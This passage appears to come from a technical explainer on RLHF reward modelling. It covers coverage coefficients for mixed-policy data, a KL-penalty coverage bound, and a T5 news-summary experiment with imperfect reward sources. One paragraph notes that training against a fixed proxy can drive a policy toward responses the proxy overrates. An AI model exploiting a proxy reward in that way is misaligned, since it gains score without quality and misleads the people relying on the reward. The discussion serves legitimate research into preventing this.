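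| Source of the training responses | Share of first kind | Share of second kind | C | Comparisons needed, relative to C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1% | 99% | 25.3 | 638 |
| Policy 2 | 90% | 10% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Half from each | 45.5% | 54.5% | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The mixture does much better than either policy alone. In general, a response is at least 1/k as likely under an equal mixture of k policies as under any one of them, so the mixture's coefficient is at most k times the best individual policy's. A developer who does not know in advance which policy is closest to π* can limit the risk by collecting responses from several.

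How much harm unseen responses cause depends on coverage. Disagreement between reward models about these responses does little harm if π* seldom produces them and training does not lead the policy towards them. The guarantee assumes a suitable training method and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Training against a fixed proxy, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, can still move the policy towards responses that the proxy overrates.

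In a new result on training with a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues prove that a policy whose penalised reward is close to the best achievable also covers the best policy well. An imperfect reward model can therefore help produce a policy whose responses are worth judging. The bound contains a factor of roughly exp(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. When R is 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 485 million, so the bound guarantees good coverage only for policies whose penalised reward is already extremely close to the best achievable.

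Another test of the idea used news summaries and a T5 model with 80 million parameters. An existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B supplied the judgements in place of human raters. The imperfect sources were two measures of similarity to reference summaries and the probabilities that two larger T5 models assigned to a summary. In each of three rounds, the method collected new judgements on responses from the policy that seemed to win most often, chosen from the current policy and those trained to maximise a source's scores.

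After the third round, the resulting policy won 54.0% of comparisons against a policy trained without the sources, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Against a policy that relied on the best source throughout, it won 50.6%. By then the method had switched back to the current policy's own responses, because the sources' policies no longer beat the current policy. The experiment gives modest support for using imperfect reward models early in training, as long as fresh judgements follow. It does not show that varied judgements remove cues, because the simulated rater was a reward model and any cue it rewarded would have counted as quality.
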